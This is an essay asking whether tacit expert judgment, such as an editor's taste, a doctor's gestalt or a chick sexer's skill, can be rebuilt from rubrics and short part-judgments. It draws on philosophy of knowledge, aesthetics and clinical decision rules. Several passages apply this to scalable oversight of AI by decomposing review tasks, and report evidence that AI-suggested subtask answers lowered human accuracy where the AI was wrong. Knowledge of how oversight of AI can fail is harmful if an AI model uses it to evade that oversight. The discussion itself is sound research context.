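# Whether aesthetic taste and expert intuition can be rebuilt from short explicit judgments

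## What it would mean to rebuild a judgment from short ones

A holistic judgment is a verdict on something as a whole, made without working through stated steps. An editor who finishes a manuscript and knows the magazine should print it has made one, and so has a doctor who looks at a patient and feels that something is seriously wrong. A short explicit judgment is a brief recorded answer to one specific question, such as "which of these two is better?" or "has the patient coughed up blood?". The question is how far a set of short explicit judgments can replace a holistic one. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long studied this, and AI researchers have taken it up more recently.

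Replacing an expert's judgment with short ones is attractive because other people can check the short answers, combine them, or give the questions to somebody less experienced. But experts often cannot say what they base their judgments on. They rely on what is usually called tacit knowledge, which shows in what people do or judge but which they cannot fully state. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collect examples from many professions, including editors and humorists who decline to state their standards even when asked, and court judges who say they decide by hunch and reason afterwards.

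### Three cases

Suppose an editor has room for one of two short stories, such as this pair from the experiments of Spangher and colleagues. Both respond to the same prompt about a necromancer, a sorcerer who raises the dead. One is a scene between a master and an apprentice, and about half of it is dialogue. The other has no dialogue and is told in the first person by a narrator who was "never one for grand gestures".

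A scientist with time for only one of two research ideas may have to choose before either has any results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss such choices in AI safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They count steering a body of research among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgment.

A doctor examining a breathless patient has to decide whether a clot has lodged in the arteries of the lung (pulmonary embolism). The symptoms are vague, and many less serious illnesses share them. Barais, Morio and colleagues (2014), in *I Can't Find Anything Wrong*, interviewed 28 French family doctors about how they came to suspect a clot. Their suspicion came from the absence of signs pointing to anything else, a sudden change in the patient, a gut feeling of alarm, and the memory of a clot they had once missed. None used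 a scoring rule, and several stressed the importance of their overall view of a patient they knew. Hospital doctors call such an impression gestalt. Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, describe it as a synthesis of the entire clinical picture that emphasizes the first impression.

The cases differ in how easily a judgment can be checked. A scan or a few months of follow-up will usually show whether the doctor was right. The scientist may wait decades to find out, and the editor has no check that is independent of other people's taste.

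### What the judge sees and what the judge may answer

Proposals for replacing holistic judgment restrict the judge in three ways, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

In a whole-object comparison, the editor reads both stories in full and then says only which is better, a single bit of information. Whatever the editor notices about pace or voice still influences the choice, as do years of reading manuscripts, but the record holds only the result. The scientist can compare two full proposals in the same way. The doctor has one patient and nothing to compare, so the short answer becomes a grade. In a study of 1,038 French and Belgian patients summarised by NEJM Clinician, emergency doctors wrote down their impression of the chance of a clot as low, moderate or high.

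A criterion judgment is a short answer about whether, or how far, an object meets one criterion stated in words. The editor still reads both stories whole, but now says whether the text's rhythm holds when read aloud, or whether small tensions keep the reader reading. Both criteria come from Spangher and colleagues, who found them among the most useful for predicting readers' votes on stories. Their judge was a language model, which also had the full text for every criterion.

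A rubric is a list of such criteria, which a judge scores one by one and combines into a total. The choice of criteria and weights can decide the winner. For the necromancer prompt, Spangher and colleagues ranked 22 stories with two models. One used only the criterion scores, while the other had also learned from the texts and from readers' past votes. The scene with the apprentice came top of the criteria ranking, with full marks on every criterion of escalation and payoff and zero on both criteria of voice. The first-person account had the opposite scores and came top of the other ranking. Each of these two stories ranked about tenth in the other list. Spangher and colleagues had no human verdicts on these stories, so the example shows that the two methods disagree but not which one ranks the stories better.

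Applying a written criterion still takes intuition. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Peer review among the inspectors reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

Medicine has an even plainer example in the Wells score, a rubric for patients with a suspected clot in the lung. One item, worth three points, asks whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis or at least as likely as any other. The question is short, but a doctor needs the entire picture to answer it. In *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems*, Medson, Yu and colleagues (2022) calculated Wells scores after the fact from the hospital records of 1,566 patients. The high-risk group had 844 patients when everybody got the three points, but 147 when only patients whose record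 listed a clot among the possible diagnoses or mentioned a scoring rule got them. Almost 700 patients therefore changed groups based on an answer that only the treating doctor could have supplied. *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer in the Prediction of Pulmonary Embolism* describes an attempt to replace the vague item with firm criteria, which did not make the score significantly better at separating patients with clots from the rest.

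A part judgment comes from a judge who sees only a small piece of the object, or a brief message about it. Several people now share the editor's job. One reads a single paragraph of the necromancer story and reports whether the sentences read awkwardly. Another reads only two such reports and has to name the better story. Decomposition means replacing one question with smaller ones whose answers combine to answer it. Paul Christiano's 2018 proposal for supervising AI takes this far enough that no judge reads more than a short message. William Saunders points out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that people draw on implicit knowledge when they see a whole task, and that judges who see only pieces have to do without the part of that knowledge that can't be broken up.

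Some criteria are easier than others to split into short judgments. A reader can test rhythm one paragraph at a time. But payoff depends on whether the ending fulfills expectations set up in the opening, so a reader who sees only one page can't judge it. Someone would have to give the reader of the ending a note about the opening, and deciding what to put in that note already takes a good part of an editor's skill.

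A judge comparing whole objects can use intuition, and the comparison records only the result, whereas a judge shown one part lacks the object that the intuition works on. If an editor's comparisons of whole stories produce a steady ranking, short answers can record that editor's taste, but this doesn't show that the editor could write the taste down, still less that readers of single pages could reassemble it. A rubric that reproduces the editor's choices is stronger evidence that the taste can be rebuilt, but only by readers who apply the rubric with the full text open. It is somewhat safer to infer from success with single pages to success with whole stories. If answers about single pages added up to the editor's verdict, a reader of the whole story could presumably answer the same questions, though knowing the ending might change their opinion of page three. If an editor's comparisons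 of whole stories contradict one another, there is no settled verdict for a rubric or a team of page readers to reproduce.

These differences matter for AI oversight. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, note that the people who check AI systems face longer and more complex outputs with every generation of models, and that some of this work is becoming too large for one person to inspect. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, points out that a single overall score for a long response is hard to produce and to interpret. She proposes that experts specify the small items of information that matter and that the AI only look for them. Other proposals split the checking itself into subtasks. Bowkis and colleagues object that some subtasks will still call for judgment, such as how relevant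 an experiment is to the overall conclusion, and say it is unclear whether these are easier to judge than the original task. Early results are mixed. Shi and colleagues tested a scheme in which a model divides a question into subtasks, suggests answers where it is confident and leaves the rest to people. Over 3,957 questions, human committees were 64.5% accurate with the scheme and 62.5% without it, but on the questions the AI had got wrong, they were 21.8% accurate with it and 36.2% without it. On one of the eight datasets, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people there mostly reviewed its answers and seldom gave their own.

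### Four standards of success

Whether that scheme helped depends on what one wanted from it, and the same is true of any attempt to rebuild a judgment.

The most direct standard is that the short judgments, once combined, give the verdict the expert would have given. This suits a magazine that wants only its own editor's taste, but it suits a scientist less well because experts can be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues' example of unreliable scientific judgment is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. Matching those physicists' judgments perfectly would have meant continuing to recommend work on the aether.

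When later events show who was right, we can check whether the method predicts them as well as the expert does, or better. Diagnosing a clot in the lung fits this standard best. For research ideas, the choice of outcome matters. Spangher and colleagues found that, within academia, the measures that predict a paper's citations agree only weakly with those that predict prizes (a rank correlation of 0.47). For a story, the later outcomes are sales, awards and votes, which are also readers' judgments.

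One can also require the method to give the expert's reasons, which agreement on verdicts does not guarantee. Spangher and colleagues cite studies in which scientific reviewers made holistic judgments and then used explicit criteria to justify them. A rubric built from such justifications might predict the reviewers' verdicts well and still misdescribe how they reached them.

These standards concern objects that already exist. But editors also commission and repair stories, and scientists have to come up with ideas before they can choose between them, so whether a method helps people produce good work is a separate question from whether it ranks work well. A method may rank every story correctly without helping a writer with the next one. It may even do harm if a writer who works towards the rubric finds easy ways to score well without improving the story. Spangher and colleagues had their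 models choose among finished stories and left training a model against such rankings to future work.

Medical data show that a rule can meet one of these standards and fail another. In the YEARS rule, a simplified form of the Wells score, the doctor answers three questions: does the patient have signs of a clot in the leg, has the patient coughed up blood, and is a clot in the lung the most likely diagnosis? A blood test then measures D-dimer, a fragment that clots release as they dissolve. If all three answers are no, a level below 1,000 nanograms per millilitre rules out a clot in the lung. If any answer is yes, the level has to be below 500. Van Maanen, la Roi-Teeuw and colleagues (2025), in *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism*, followed 748 patients of Dutch family doctors for three months. The rule cleared 603 of them, of whom three had a clot, a failure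 rate of 0.5% against an accepted limit of 3%. Of the 145 patients marked for a scan, 38 had a clot.

The rule therefore does well when checked against outcomes, although van Maanen and colleagues did not compare it with doctors working without it. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* reports that in eight of nine such comparisons for the older Wells score, the score and the doctors' judgment missed similar proportions of clots, though not necessarily in the same patients.

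The rule did not always agree with the doctors. In the Dutch data, the closest measure of a doctor's own verdict is the third question, which asked whether a clot was the most likely diagnosis. Doctors answered yes for 92 patients. The published totals imply that the rule cleared at least 12 of these patients and marked for a scan at least 65 others for whom the doctor had answered no. None of the patients it cleared despite a yes turned out to have a clot, so the rule was right to disagree with the doctor in those cases. The comparison was uneven, however, because the rule includes a blood test whose result most of the doctors had not seen when they answered.

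The rule produces three ticks and a number, with no further reasons. Of the 707 patients without a clot, 177 had muscle pain and 66 had pneumonia, which the doctors had to find out by other means. The third question records only a yes or no, so it leaves out the considerations that Barais and colleagues heard about in their interviews, such as a sudden change in the patient.

In medicine, the counterpart of producing good work is thinking of the clot in the first place, and the short questions can't help with that because doctors ask them only once they suspect a clot. Barais and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors who had sent a patient to hospital, where a clot was then found. Four of them had not suspected one. They had pneumonia, heart disease or some other illness in mind, and would have had no reason to apply a rule for clots. Another rule, PERC, has eight yes-or-no criteria that can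 end the search for a clot, but *Advances in the diagnosis of acute pulmonary embolism* reserves it for patients in whom the doctor's gestalt suspicion is already low.

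## What makes knowledge tacit

Gut feelings like those of the French family doctors make it tempting to think that no set of explicit questions could replace an expert. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts cannot state the rule they follow.
2. Explicit judgments cannot contain what experts cannot state.
3. Therefore explicit judgments cannot rebuild expertise.

Experts often fail to state their rule, but they fail for different reasons, and the reason matters. The premise about what explicit judgments can contain is the weaker one.

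### Relying on clues without attending to them

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge". His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others, but they usually can't say how they recognise it.

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explains tacit knowledge with two kinds of awareness. A person has focal awareness of what they are attending to and subsidiary awareness of the clues they rely on to do so. Someone feeling their way in the dark with a stick at first notices it knocking against their palm. With practice they feel the object at the far end instead, and they stop attending to the knocks although they still depend on them. In Polanyi's terms, they attend from the knocks to the object. He thought that medical students make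 the same shift over the weeks they spend learning to see shapes in a lung X-ray, and that scientists make it when they sense a pattern in their observations.

Polanyi argues that people can report what they attend to but are unsure or unaware of what they rely on without attending to it. Some of the clues they rely on, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, are never consciously felt on their own. Others can be noticed but lose their meaning when a person focuses on them. For example, a word repeated many times turns into noise, and a pianist who concentrates on their fingers may be unable to keep playing.

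Experts do, however, attend to their verdicts. An editor who relies on the sentences while attending to the story can report that the story is good without knowing which sentences made it so. Polanyi's account therefore gives no reason to expect trouble when an editor names the better of two stories, but it gives some reason to worry about criterion judgments, because a question about rhythm turns the editor's attention to something the editor normally relies on. Experiments are needed to find out whether this spoils the verdict, as it spoils the pianist's playing.

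Polanyi also made the stronger claim that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". His example is a formula for staying upright on a bicycle: steer towards the side you are falling to, in a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of your speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Nobody learns to cycle by memorizing this formula. Polanyi is right that people must understand an instruction before they can follow it, and that further instructions can't supply all of that understanding. But this is no objection to short judgments made by people, because they already have that understanding when they fill in a rubric.

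### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that skill consists in applying rules. In *The Concept of Mind*, he observes that people learn by practice to sensibly call others careful, vain or witty, although they can't state the principles that govern these words. He also argued that the idea leads to an infinite regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs in several versions. Suppose every intelligent act required consulting a proposition first. People can consult a proposition well or badly, since a chess player may recall a maxim that fits the position or one that doesn't. To do it well, the player would first have to consult another proposition about which maxim to recall. Consulting that one well would require a third, and so on without end, so the player could never move.

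The philosopher Carl Ginet replied that people can use knowledge without consulting it. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, acting on the knowledge that this will open it without putting that knowledge into words, even silently. If Ginet is right, the regress argument refutes only the view that skilled people go over their rules before they act. They might still be following rules that never come to mind.

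*Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016) defends a narrower conclusion with the example of Bob, who is stuck on a mathematical puzzle. Bob knows that it often helps to restate such puzzles in terms of pairs of whole numbers. If somebody asked him whether this might help, he would say yes at once, but nobody asks and the idea never occurs to him. He has the knowledge but lacks the skill of bringing it to mind in time. A short question would have made up for this, and a rubric can supply such questions. But somebody must already know which question to ask, and a fixed list covers only the considerations its makers foresaw.

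The same paper points out that people find it much easier to recognize someone else's clever reply than to think of one. James Joyce's sentences had never occurred to his readers, so underrating them wasn't the problem. A method for helping writers has to address the difficulty of coming up with good writing, which a method that only ranks finished stories avoids.

Ryle's regress is also relevant to written criteria. In one version, a student accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too and still can't see it. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to carry out the inference, an ability that extra information won't supply. Similarly, a reader who can't tell whether a story's "small tensions" keep people reading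 may gain little from a second page explaining the criterion. The food-safety inspectors fit this pattern, since they disagreed no less when they got more rules. At some point a person has to apply a criterion without further guidance. But the regress doesn't establish how much skill this takes, and answering "is this bump round or flat?" takes very little.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, argued that beginners follow rules, while experts no longer use them and respond directly to the situation as they see it. Skilled typists, for instance, slow down when they consciously follow the rules by which they learned. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes the sociologist Harry Collins's reply that this is a fact about human beings and has no bearing on typing as a task, since a machine could scan a text and type it out by rule at least as fast. If Dreyfus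 is right, an expert who tries to explain a decision may only recite the beginner's rules, which is a good reason to distrust rubrics that experts write from introspection. Even then, some other rules might still give the same verdicts as the expert.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject the contrast on which Ryle's position depends, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their view, someone who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way they could swim. They argue partly from the grammatical similarity between "Mary knows how to swim" and "Mary knows where to find a newspaper", since knowing where to find a newspaper is knowing a fact. One objection is that a non-swimmer can watch a swimmer, learn from an instructor that this is a way they could swim, and still be unable to swim. Defenders answer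 that the swimmer knows this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which the onlooker lacks. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this does not solve the problem.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares practical modes of presentation to computer programs, which break a task into the smallest steps that the system can already carry out. If an editor's taste had this form, it would consist of smaller steps, but only that editor might be able to take them, and the editor might be unable to list them.

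Stanley and Williamson's view, if correct, would rule out the strongest version of the argument from tacit knowledge, which holds that expertise is the wrong sort of thing for any proposition to capture. But it would not give anyone a rubric. The fact that the editor knows might be "this is how to tell a living story from a dead one", where "this" refers to something the editor does while reading, and nobody can copy that onto a form. Ryle's view does not prevent anyone from recording the verdicts that an ability produces.

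### Three things that "cannot say" can mean

Knowledge can be tacit because the expert has never put it into words, because the expert can't, or because nobody could. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes roughly these three kinds, which he calls relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words if somebody made the effort. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that no scientist succeeded without talking to someone who knew how, even with written sources. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins attributes much of this to ordinary causes: people keep secrets, or do not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. An editor who refuses to discuss standards may have knowledge of this kind, which a patient interviewer could draw out.

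Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge in the body that its owner can't describe, such as how to balance on a bicycle, though someone else may be able to describe it. Human cyclists can't use Polanyi's formula for balancing, but Collins suggests that a robot with faster reactions might. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that he has changed the subject from what the cyclist knows to how bicycles stay up, and that a robot can't make the cyclist's knowledge any less tacit. This is a fair criticism of a theory of knowledge. It also matters to someone who wants the expert's own reasons, but not to someone who only wants to replace the expert's verdicts, since a description of the task is enough for that.

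Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in one. A cyclist in traffic needs it to deal with other road users. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work but can't judge how far a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Collins holds that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he allows that some genius may one day explain how societies work.

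The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and an editor presumably has all of them. The collective kind is the most serious obstacle to a written rule for taste, because whether a plot twist feels stale depends on what readers have been reading lately, and a rule written this year may be wrong in five years. If Collins is right, a fixed rule can't replace people who share the reading community's sense of things. But an editor who belongs to that community can still use this shared sense to answer "is this stale?" in one word.

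### Chick sexing

Chick sexing is a standard example of knowledge that its owners can't explain. Egg producers want to remove male chicks as soon as they hatch, but the comb and other outward signs of sex appear only about a month later. Professional sexers open the chick's vent and spend about half a second looking at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. They can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports their claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One sexer recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (*Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, The Last Word on Nothing).

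To find out what chick sexers were seeing, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the critical region in each of 18 pictures. They noticed that the bead inside the circles bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers called males "round" and females "pointy", so part of the rule was already in words, but none of the sexers they interviewed could recall a simple diagram of it from their training.

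They then tested the rule on 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures, nine of which showed males, without feedback. Those at one university then spent about a minute with a sheet that explained where to look, described male beads as round like a ball or watermelon and female beads as pointed or flat, and included drawings of each. Those at another university got no sheet. Both groups sorted the pictures again in a different order.

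The novices averaged 60.5% correct on the first attempt, and those with the sheet averaged 84% on the second. The uninstructed group fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals averaging 24 years' experience scored 72% on the same pictures. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the pictures, the correlation between novices' and professionals' accuracy rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards, higher than the 0.57 between two random halves of the professionals.

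The study doesn't show that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. Biederman and Shiffrar tested the rule only on the 18 pictures from which they had worked it out, and the novices had not learned to handle a bird. The two groups came from different universities, and the description of the method implies that half of the 36 participants received no instruction, while the results give 16. The pictures also put the professionals at a disadvantage. They came from a catalogue of rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can squeeze the bead to see its shape better. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals' expected score rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%, both still well below what sexers achieve at work.

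The similar pattern of mistakes also doesn't prove that the professionals use the rule. A picture in which a hollow bead looks round will mislead anyone who goes by shape, and all five professionals got one such picture wrong. But they said they matched birds to types they remembered, and one sexer counted 45 types for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that this matching helps with the rare birds whose bead has no clear shape.

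Even so, the result counts against Polanyi's claim that what students learn in classes on identifying rocks, plants and diseases "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures". A page of words and pictures conveyed a good deal of this skill. What the sexers had left unsaid was closer to what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge than to any deeper kind, since it was short and an outsider found it by asking an expert where to look.

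How far this applies to other experts depends on whether they too rely on a simple feature in a fixed place. Biederman and Shiffrar give tanks as a second example. In their drawings of seven models, only the Warsaw Pact tanks have turrets that are completely rounded at the rear. They accept that some objects have no such feature, and that people then have to compare many cues at once or match the object against remembered examples. Stories seem to be like this, because the payoff of an ending isn't in any one place on the page, and a feature that helps one story may ruin another. A chick sexer in doubt can also cut the bird open to get an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but an interviewer who thinks they have found an editor's rule can only check it against more of the editor's verdicts.

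### What a series of verdicts can carry

The sexers' training shows that explicit judgments can contain what experts cannot state. Trainees sorted live birds, and experts checked the results. The experts could do this by saying only "male" or "female", without mentioning shape. The sexers estimated that they reached 95% accuracy after an average of 2.4 months. They must have learned some things by being shown, such as how to hold the bird, but much of what they learned to see came from corrections that didn't describe it.

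Polanyi cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary as evidence for tacit knowledge. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they couldn't say which syllables they were. An observer who noted "reacted" or "did not react" beside each syllable could use the notes to list the ones that came before shocks. Together, the notes would contain knowledge that the participant had but couldn't state, although no single note would describe it.

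The premise is plausible only if "contain" means that a single judgment states the rule. A series of judgments can also contain a rule if someone can work it out from them. With two options each time, *n* choices can form 2ⁿ different patterns. Ten comparisons in which an editor says only "this one" or "that one" could therefore identify which of 1,024 possible rules the editor is following, provided that each comparison eliminates half of the remaining rules.

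This calculation assumes that somebody has a list of possible rules, and with tacit knowledge nobody does. Biederman knew the chick pictures from a psychology textbook and knew that they showed males and females, but he studied them on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference. Knowing the answers didn't help him until Carlson's circles showed him where to look. Many rules also fit any finite set of verdicts, and rules that agree on 18 pictures may disagree on the nineteenth. A statistical model can learn from verdicts without anyone putting a rule into words. The articulability gap measures how much better such a model predicts preferences than the best stated criteria do.

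In all of these cases the person who gave the verdict saw the whole object, and that is how the knowledge got into the record. Readers who see only single pages can't add it this way, however many answers they give. In chick sexing a partial view would hardly matter, because most of the information is in the bead.

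## Whether aesthetic qualities follow from an object's parts

Biederman and Shiffrar could find the chick sexers' rule because a chick's sex shows in one small bump. A critic who calls a vase delicate may have no single feature to point to, because the colour, the curve and the thinness of the glass all contribute. If a list of such features could replace the critic's judgment, people without taste could answer short questions about colour and curve, and somebody else could add up the answers.

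According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic*, some literary theorists in the early eighteenth century wanted to give criticism the mathematical rigour that Descartes had given physics. Jean-Baptiste Dubos objected in 1719 that people find out whether a stew is good by tasting it, not by examining the proportions of its ingredients. David Hume also thought of taste as a kind of sense, but he added that people often need to reason a lot about a complicated work before they can respond to it properly.

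### Dependence without inference

The British philosopher Frank Sibley gave the modern version of Dubos's objection in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), which divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a painting uses pale colours or that a novel has many characters. It takes taste to tell that the painting is serene or that the characters never come to life. By taste he means an ability to notice things, not a set of likes and dislikes. He calls words such as "serene", "graceful" and "garish" aesthetic terms, and he claims that no set of non-aesthetic features guarantees that one of them applies.

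Sibley thinks that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase is delicate because of its pale colour and its curve, and a different colour might ruin it. But he denies that someone who had never seen the vase could learn that it is pale, thin and slightly curved, and infer that it must be delicate. In mathematical terms, dependence means that some function assigns a degree of delicacy to every complete list of features. It doesn't follow that anyone can write the function down, or find its value for a new vase without looking.

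Many everyday words lack strict definitions, but Sibley argues that aesthetic terms are looser still. Being good at chess can count only towards a person's intelligence, and enough abilities of this kind establish that the person is intelligent. Offer, acceptance and similar conditions are enough to make a contract unless something such as fraud voids it. By contrast, slimness and pale colour usually go with delicacy, but they go equally well with being insipid or anaemic. A good and a bad painting in the manner of Degas may have more features in common than either has with a good Fragonard. Regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

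Sibley allows some exceptions. A description can rule a quality out. For example, a painting that consists only of a bar or two of very pale blue and grey on pale fawn can't be garish. A sufficiently unpleasant description of a face, such as one that includes a missing eye and a wart-covered nose, may even guarantee that the face is ugly. He considers such guarantees rare and untypical.

He also denies that the problem is a shortage of words or mere complexity. Even with a sample of every exact shade and curve, he says, nobody could state conditions for delicacy, because the colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. This seems too strong. If delicacy depends on an object's features, an exact copy of a delicate vase is delicate too, so a complete enough description would justify calling a vase delicate. But somebody has to look at the first vase to find out that it is delicate,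 and the description doesn't establish whether a slightly different vase is.

How much slight differences in an object matter is a question of fact. Sibley imagines a man without taste who uses careful observation and guesswork to work out rules for calling things delicate. He grants that this man "might frequently say the right things", but adds that a small change in an object could ruin the man's calculations and that he might as easily have been wrong as right. Sibley had no data on how often such a man would go wrong. His claim is about what guarantees that an aesthetic term applies, so a rule could still give the right answer nine times in ten. The man could therefore match an expert's verdicts quite well without having the expert's reasons, since he would only be guessing that an object is delicate.

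### Features that always count in a work's favour

In *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic* (2001), a reprint of a 1965 paper, Sibley separates aesthetic judgments, such as that a thing is graceful, from purely evaluative verdicts, such as that it is good. Someone could agree that nobody can infer grace from lines and colours and still hold that grace, once a person with taste has seen it, always makes a work better. A rubric could then add up judgments about qualities like grace.

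The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley defended general criteria of this sort. *Slutreplik* (Wilhelmi 1999) quotes a passage in which he names unity, complexity and intensity, and says that critics can meaningfully appeal to them for auditory, visual and verbal works alike. One objection is that a feature can help one work and harm another. Beardsley's own example was humour. The gravedigger's jokes in *Hamlet* heighten the tension, while a joke in another play may dissolve it. He replied that humour is only a secondary criterion, which counts when it raises a primary one such as intensity. In his view, more intensity is always a merit, provided that unity and complexity don't suffer.

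This reply makes the criteria harder to apply. Anyone can count the jokes in a play, but judging its intensity requires considering the whole play. The proviso also matters in practice, because an editor who asks for a more complex plot will often get a less unified one.

In a 1959 footnote, Sibley denied that qualities such as balance and depth are criteria for calling a work good. He came much closer to Beardsley in a 1983 essay, *General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics*, which held that qualities such as grace, elegance and wit are merits by default. Someone who praises a story for its wit need not explain why wit is good, but someone who faults it for its wit must explain why, for instance by saying that the jokes weaken the horror. So a merit can become a defect through its effect on the rest of the work. *Aesthetic Concepts, Objectivity and Evaluation*, a thesis from Belgrade, argues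 that Sibley's position is nevertheless fundamentally particularist, which roughly means that what a quality does for a work depends on the work.

A rubric can rely on defaults that have exceptions, as long as the exceptions are rare or predictable.

### Adding up features

Suppose that *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *xₙ* are a story's scores on *n* features. The simplest rubric multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

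V = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An extra point on one feature then changes the total by the same amount whatever else the story contains, an independence that rubrics usually take for granted. If features affect one another, the formula also needs interaction terms, which multiply scores together:

V = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁x₂ + w₁₃x₁x₃ + …

If w₁₂ is positive, the first feature is worth more when the second is also high. If w₁₂ is negative and large enough in magnitude, a high value of the second feature can turn the first from a merit into a defect.

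Suppose stories differ only in their diction, which is plain or ornate, and their subject, which is comic or tragic. Plain comedies and ornate tragedies succeed and score 10 points, while ornate comedies and plain tragedies fail and score 0.

| | Comic subject | Tragic subject | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diction | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Ornate diction | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If all four combinations are equally common, someone who learns only a story's diction or only its subject knows no more about its chances of success than before. Suppose a rubric gives *p* points for plain diction, *o* for ornate, *c* for comic and *t* for tragic. The successful stories score *p* + *c* and *o* + *t*, and the failures score *p* + *t* and *o* + *c*. Each pair of scores adds up to *p* + *o* + *c* + *t*, so no choice of points can make both successes score higher than both failures.

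The interaction term solves the problem. If plain and comic are coded as −1, and ornate and tragic as +1, then V = 5 + 5 × diction × subject gives all four values in the table. The formula amounts to one short question, whether the diction suits the subject. A judge who sees the whole story can answer it. So can someone who has not read any of it, if one reader reports "ornate", another reports "comic", and somebody has said which pairs work. Separate scoring fails because it asks each reader how good their feature is, which they can't answer without knowing the other feature. Each reader can still say what their feature is, and they have to include that in their report.

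A rubric based on past stories can go wrong less visibly when some combinations are more common than others. Suppose a magazine has received 100 stories, 40 of them plain comedies and 20 of each other kind. Plain diction looks like a merit, because 40 of the 60 plain stories succeeded and only 20 of the 40 ornate ones did. The same is true of comic subjects. A least-squares fit that adds separate scores for diction and subject predicts 7.1 points for a plain comedy, 5.7 for a plain tragedy or an ornate comedy, and 4.3 for an ornate tragedy. It ranks the ornate tragedies last, although all of them succeeded.

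Most interactions are probably milder than this. If plain comedies are worth 3 points, ornate comedies 4, plain tragedies 5 and ornate tragedies 8, then ornate diction adds more to a tragedy than to a comedy, but it always adds something. The best-fitting sum of separate scores for genre and diction is off by at most half a point and ranks all four correctly. Interactions therefore do little harm to a rubric as long as each feature always moves the score in the same direction. They are a more serious problem in cases like Sibley's regular metre, where the direction changes.

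Interactions can also involve three or more features. Twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A formula with a weight for every possible combination can reproduce any pattern of values, but it needs 2²⁰ weights, which is more than a million. So once the list of relevant features is complete, a formula is possible even if holism is true, but it may be far too long for anyone to learn from an editor's verdicts. When Sibley writes that an aesthetic quality depends on "exactly this individual or unique combination", he is in effect claiming that the large combinations matter. A short list of questions can work only if most of the value depends on single features and a few pairs.

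### Moore's organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point about value in general. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he calls a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and that being conscious of something often has little value too, but that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value. He added that even things with no value of their own seem able to form a whole of great value, as the diction and the subject do in the table.

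Moore held that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it, and that any extra value belongs to the whole. Other philosophers say the part's own value changes. In the example, Moore would give ornate diction and a tragic subject nothing each and put all 10 points on the combination. His opponents could say that ornate diction is worth 10 points in a tragedy and nothing in a comedy. Both accounts give the same total, and both require someone to judge the combination. On Moore's account, a reader who sees only the diction can value it correctly, but adding up the values of the parts still gives the wrong total, while on the other account the reader can't value the diction without knowing the subject.

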